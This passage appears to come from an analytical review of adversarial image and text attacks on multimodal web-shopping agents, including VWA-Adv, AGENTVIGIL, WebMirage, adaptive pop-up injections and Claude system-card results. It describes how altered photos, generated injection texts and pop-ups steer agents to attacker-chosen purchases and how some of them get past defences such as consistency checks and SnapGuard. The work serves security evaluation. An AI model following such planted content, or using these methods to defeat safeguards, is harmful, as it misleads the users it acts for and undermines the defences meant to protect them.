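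An average can obscure the cases that an attacker would look for. The first edge on that path has an average ratio of 1.128, but the ratio was below about 0.65 in half of the pairs and much higher in a minority. The size of a change also does not show whether it helps an attacker. Replacing "red" with "blue" in a caption changes one word but may change which item the agent buys, while rewording the whole caption may not affect the purchase. ARE counts only outputs that could lead to the attacker's goal, so it can put an upper limit on the attack's success rate. If 38% of the captions are bad, this attack cannot succeed more than 38% of the time against any policy model that relies on them, whereas a sensitivity of 0.38 would imply no such limit.

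Nilayam and Nayak also define a bifurcation threshold, the smallest change in a component's output that sends the system down a different path. Neither the average sensitivity nor an ARE weight shows how small that change can be. In some cases, the planner's output moved by only about 0.01 on their scale, but that was enough to flip a category and change the system's path. A developer could look for such cases before anyone has written an attack. However, Nilayam and Nayak studied ordinary variation between runs and controlled changes, not attacks, and their figures hold only near the configuration they measured.

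A developer can also add or remove one component at a time. Chiang, Lee and colleagues (2025) did this with GPT-4o in *Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable Than Standalone LLMs?*, but in their experiments the user was the attacker. They made ten harmful requests, three times each, and counted how often the model clearly refused. As a plain chatbot, GPT-4o refused every time. Its refusal rate fell to 93.3% when they also put the request in the system prompt, which normally holds the developer's standing instructions. The rate fell to 73.3% when the model also had to choose its actions step by step, and to 53.3% when it received web pages and a history of its earlier actions.

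Choosing actions step by step made no difference unless the request was also in the system prompt. An ARE graph would not show this interaction, because the position of a request within a prompt is not a connection between components. However, each set-up had only 30 responses, so the first drop was two responses and the next two drops were six each. The size of each change may also depend on the order in which Chiang and colleagues added the components.

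Chiang and colleagues also moved the complete agent from mock websites to real ones. Clear refusals fell from 53.3% to 10%, but completed harmful tasks also fell, from 33.3% to 3.3%, apparently because the agent struggled with the more complicated pages. VWA-Adv also uses simulated sites, and its attacks succeed only if the agent carries out the attacker's goal, so the same altered photo might have a different success rate against the same agent on real sites.

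## Defences, newer models and tests by other groups

### The defences that Wu and colleagues tried

Wu and colleagues tested several defences on the GPT-4o agent with the open captioner, where the captioner attack had succeeded in 31% of tasks. The simplest defence separated the page's content from the user's request and warned GPT-4o to ignore adversarial instructions and to trust the picture when picture and text disagreed. This did not lower the success rate, and neither did a stricter version that told the model to stop as soon as it detected a contradiction or a planted instruction. Both versions rely on GPT-4o to detect the problem, but neither makes thumbnails easier for it to see.

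They also had GPT-4o paraphrase all untrusted text before the policy model read it, hoping to make the attacker's wording less effective. The attack success rate fell to 27.5%, or seven fewer tasks out of 200, which is less than one standard error and could easily be chance. A paraphrase is also meant to keep the meaning, so if a false caption describes a red motorbike as blue, a good paraphrase will too.

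In the third defence, a consistency check, the agent asked GPT-4o to caption each image on the page separately and replaced the text on the page if it disagreed with the caption. This brought the captioner attack's success rate close to zero, but it needed a model call for every image. About 70% of the pages in the tests had more than ten images, so each of those could require more than ten extra calls.

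An attacker who knows about the check can switch to the CLIP attack on GPT-4o's captions. Wu and colleagues did not test this attack against the check, but they could reuse the edge weight of 0.38 from the self-captioning agent, which gets its captions in the same way. The CLIP attack could therefore succeed in at most 38% of tasks by corrupting the captions.

The actual rate would probably be lower, since the self-captioning agent achieved the attacker's goal in only 19% of tasks, but a better attack would raise the limit.

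Wu and colleagues think GPT-4o was more resistant than GPT-4V because it was trained to follow an instruction hierarchy. This is a guess, because they had no version of GPT-4o without that training to compare it with, and the two models may differ in many other ways.

### Why MELON left the tasks out

*MELON* left out VWA-Adv because image-only misdirection had a 1% success rate, which is the strongest challenge to the severity of these attacks. The paper focuses on misdirection because it usually poses the more serious security risk.

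The MELON defence runs the agent a second time at each step, replacing the user's request with a neutral request to summarise the content. If both runs make nearly the same tool call, the call probably came from the content rather than the user, so MELON stops the agent. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, messaging, travel and office tasks, MELON cut the average success rate of four text injections on GPT-4o from 16.06% to 0.24%. It also roughly doubled the number of model calls, and with no attack, the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 80% to 68%.

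The 1% figure is good evidence that an altered photo alone could rarely make GPT-4o abandon the user's request. It does not cover illusioning, which may be enough for a dishonest seller.

MELON would also have trouble detecting a purchase caused by illusioning. If an altered photo makes a blue chair look red, the agent buys the chair because the user asked for a red one. The second run has no such request, so it should not buy anything. Because the two runs differ, MELON would treat the purchase as legitimate. Omitting VWA-Adv therefore made sense for a paper about planted instructions, but it also excluded the kind of image attack that worked best.

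### Automatically generated text injections

In *AGENTVIGIL*, Wang, Siu and colleagues (2025) used VWA-Adv to test how much text injection could be improved. Their program has GPT-4o-mini rewrite a starting set of injection texts, then tries the new versions on the agent. It favours those that succeed often or work on tasks where earlier texts had failed. The attacker needs to know only whether each attempt succeeded, and doesn't need access to the model's parameters.

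Wang and colleagues developed the texts on 99 tasks and kept another 100 for testing. On the first 99, the hand-written texts from VWA-Adv succeeded 36% of the time against GPT-4o. The starting stock reached 54%, and ten rounds of rewriting raised this to 70%. They then tried the five best texts on the 100 new tasks, with these success rates:

| Model | Hand-written texts | Generated texts |
|---|---|---|
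| GPT-4o | 44% | 59% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 29% | 54% |
| Gemini 2 Flash (experimental) | 50% | 67% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51% | 42% |

The generated texts worked better on every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Wang and colleagues suspect that Claude was more vulnerable to simple injections than to elaborate ones.

This comparison may unfairly favour the generated texts. In the paper's AgentDojo tests, an attack counted as a success if any of the five texts worked. If Wang and colleagues counted the same way on VWA-Adv, a seller who can post only one text would probably succeed less often than the reported rate.

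Across both sets of tasks, the hand-written texts succeeded about 40% of the time on GPT-4o, the same rate that Wu and colleagues had reported. *AgentTypo* had found only 5%, so that low figure probably reflects its own set-up.

Wang and colleagues also tested defences from the original paper, but left out the consistency check because of its cost. On GPT-4o, a warning reduced the generated texts' success rate from 60% to 29%, and paraphrasing reduced it to 33%. The hand-written texts' success rate fell much less, from 36% to 34% with the warning and 27% with paraphrasing. An elaborate injection may be easier for a model to recognise, or may lose more when another model rewrites it. The program did not search for new texts that could get past the defences, so an attacker who did so might succeed more often.

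They conclude that the instruction hierarchy does not protect agents well enough, because GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini still followed the generated texts in more than half of the new tasks. For GPT-4o, this conclusion depends on the guess about its training being right.

### Altered photos and open models

Two studies from 2026 tested altered photos on agents that run on open models. They found different levels of vulnerability, and much of the difference comes from the strength of the attacks.

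In *Adversarial attacks against Modern Vision-Language Models*, Paredes La Torre (2026) built a small online shop at Duke University where agents chose products from screenshots, and ran 630 trials per condition. An attack based on four CLIP models had a reported success rate of 66.9% on LLaVA-1.5 but only 15.5% on Qwen2.5-VL.

These rates count every wrong purchase, including mistakes the agent would have made anyway. Without an attack, LLaVA-1.5 bought the wrong product in 9.8% of trials and Qwen2.5-VL in 1.7%. The attack added about 57 percentage points for LLaVA-1.5 and 14 for Qwen2.5-VL. The CLIP attack was also less specific than the one on VWA-Adv. It made the photo look as different as possible from the original, without making it look like anything in particular.

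LLaVA-1.5 was an unusually easy target because its image encoder is one of the four CLIP models that the attack used. Qwen2.5-VL has a different image encoder. Paredes La Torre attributes its better results to the model's architecture, but two attacks that used Qwen2.5-VL's own parameters did even worse, at 6.5% and 7.7%. An attacker with full access to a model should be able to do at least as well as one without it, so the low rates may show that these attacks were weak rather than that Qwen2.5-VL was robust.

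A much stronger attack supports this reading. In *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) present WebMirage, which succeeded 92.5% of the time on the older Qwen2-VL with the same limit on changes to the photo. They tested six open models on 2,250 tasks, 1,710 on 13 public websites, including Amazon and Airbnb, and 540 in VisualWebArena's shop. On the public sites, they swapped the altered image into their own browser's copy of the page, so no real shopper saw it.

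WebMirage assumes that the attacker has the agent's code and the model's parameters. The attacker also knows the general layout of the site, but not the user's exact request or which other items will appear on the page. Han and colleagues used only tasks in which the agent, without an attack, chose a different item. They counted an attack as successful when the browser clicked the attacker's item. WebMirage's success rate averaged 91.9% across four agent set-ups.

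A wrong click usually led to a wrong purchase or booking. The attack succeeded in 86.9% of complete runs on the public sites with an agent called SeeAct, compared with 90.0% for the click alone. Pop-ups, login pages and loading errors caused most of the difference, and the agent rarely changed course by itself.

Earlier image attacks did far worse in the same tests. The best of them, Chameleon, had an average success rate of 17.4%. The method from VWA-Adv averaged about 12%, with rates of 14.5% and 15.6% against the two agents on public sites and 8.9% and 9.3% against the two in VisualWebArena. When the attacker's listing appeared in a new position or next to different items on the public sites, the rate fell to between 0% and 5.5%.

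These rates are far below the original 31% and 67%, but the agents and goals were different. The two public-site agents had no captioner, so Han and colleagues aimed the attack at the model's written reasoning instead. In VisualWebArena they kept a captioner but used CogVLM, an open model, to choose the actions. Every attack had the same goal, a click on the attacker's item. Stricter scoring cannot explain the gap, because VWA-Adv also checks what the agent did. The low rates are therefore evidence that the 2024 method carries over poorly to other agents, but they don't show that the original results were wrong.

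WebMirage also gets around the consistency check, succeeding 90.5% of the time with the check in place. The check is designed to detect false captions, which WebMirage doesn't need because it influences the model's choice of item directly.

Han and colleagues found defences that worked better, but these defences also made the agents much worse at ordinary tasks. Adding strong random noise to every product image reduced the attack's success rate to 45.7%, but accuracy without an attack fell from 100% to 58.5%. On the retail tasks, giving every item a new random label at each step reduced the attack's success rate from 93.8% to 11.7%, but accuracy fell to 15.9%.

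The attack's main weakness is that it depends on knowing the model. Photos prepared for one model succeeded 81.2% to 93.5% of the time on closely related models, such as a newer version, but only 4.5% to 23.8% of the time on models from other families. A seller who doesn't know which model a shopper's agent uses would therefore succeed much less often than the headline figure suggests.

In a separate test, the attack's success rate also rose with the size of the photo, from 62.8% when the photo filled 2% of the screen to 97.4% when it filled 10%. Larger pictures helped the attacker in Wu and colleagues' test with four pictures as well.

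### Altered photos and newer closed models

Attacks that transfer to closed models have improved a great deal since the CLIP attack of 2024. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, altered 100 photos, within the usual 16-level limit, so that models would describe a different picture. Their attack succeeded 93% of the time on GPT-5, 81% on Gemini 3.5 Flash and 64% on Claude Sonnet 4.6, without querying those models beforehand. When the attacker first queried the target model about 121 times per photo, the rates rose to 97%, 85% and 70%.

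The new attack made its largest gain on Claude Sonnet 4.6, where an earlier method, FOA-Attack, had succeeded only 20% of the time. FOA-Attack had already reached 92% on GPT-5 and 84% on Gemini 3.5 Flash. Extended thinking gave Claude little protection from the new attack, which still succeeded 60% of the time in that mode.

The definition of success is generous. A model compared descriptions of the altered photo and the target picture, and the attack counted as a success if their similarity score was at least 0.3 out of 1. A stricter measure requires the description to mention three chosen details of the target picture. Even with queries to the target model, only 22% of GPT-5's descriptions, 17% of Gemini's and 13% of Claude's mentioned all three. A seller who needs the model to believe a particular falsehood could therefore fail even when the attack counts as a success.

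Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) take a related approach in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*. They match the altered photo to the target picture both as a whole and in small regions. They also vary brightness and colour balance while preparing the photo, so that the changes depend less on particular image encoders. Their attack consistently outperformed earlier transfer attacks on both open and closed models.

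These results are about describing images, not controlling agents. The model receives the altered photo without a user's task, competing items or a truthful title. The CLIP attack of 2024 changed captions far more often than it changed an agent's actions.

An agent that captions every image separately, however, comes much closer to the conditions in which these attacks work best, because the consistency check sends each photo to the model alone. A modern version of the check could therefore have an edge weight well above 0.38, although neither paper measures this. Developers would need to test the check against current transfer attacks before relying on it.

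### Visible injections and adaptive attackers

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks in which the attacker places a pop-up on a page and doesn't need to hide anything in a photo. The pop-ups look like ordinary notices, such as a request to sign in again or prove that the user is human, and their buttons lead to a fake login page, a request for permissions or a file download. The button's destination is in the page's code but not in the screenshot, so a defence that only checks the screenshot can't determine where it leads.

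The adaptive attacker knows how the defence works and can revise the pop-up over as many as ten rounds, using the defence's responses. The attacks succeeded on average 91.99% of the time across 11 defence set-ups for agents that read both screenshots and page code, and 91.87% of the time across ten set-ups for agents that read only screenshots.

Adaptation accounted for only a small part of this success. Both kinds of agent ran on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, and with no defence the original pop-ups succeeded against them 89.3% and 92.0% of the time. With the defences in place, the published rates for the original pop-ups average about 81% and 78%, so adaptation added roughly 11 to 14 percentage points.

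Adapting the attacks mattered most against the few defences that had seemed to work against fixed ones. SnapGuard, which looks for suspicious features in screenshots, had limited the original pop-ups to a 15.9% success rate against agents that also read page code. After adaptation, the rate was 80.6%.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a detector on their own attack pages. It stopped all the original pop-ups, but it flagged 38.9% of harmless pop-ups for screenshot-only agents and 76.7% for agents that read page code.

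These results don't apply directly to VWA-Adv. The attacker needs an advertising slot or another way to put a pop-up on the page, whereas an ordinary seller controls only a listing. The benchmark also excludes small changes to pixels. A small open model may also be much easier to deceive than the strongest closed ones.

Anthropic's figures for its own models suggest that the choice of model does make a large difference. VentureBeat reported results from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model's safety tests. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. An attacker who could keep trying did much better, succeeding in 78.6% of cases by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with safeguards.

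The newer Claude Opus 5 did much better. The Decoder reports that its system card gives an attack success rate of 0% across 129 browser scenarios. In a separate test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic says in the card that resistance to prompt injection improved most in coding, computer use and browser use.

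Zero successes in 129 scenarios is a strong result, but if the scenarios were independent and representative, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3% at the usual 95% confidence level.

The browser figure measures resistance to prompt injection, such as hidden text on a web page. Anthropic says the simulated attacker in its browser tests for Claude's Chrome extension tries and combines many injection techniques already known to work. A photo altered to make a blue chair look red contains no instruction for the model to reject, so the 0% doesn't measure how often Opus 5 would buy the wrong chair.
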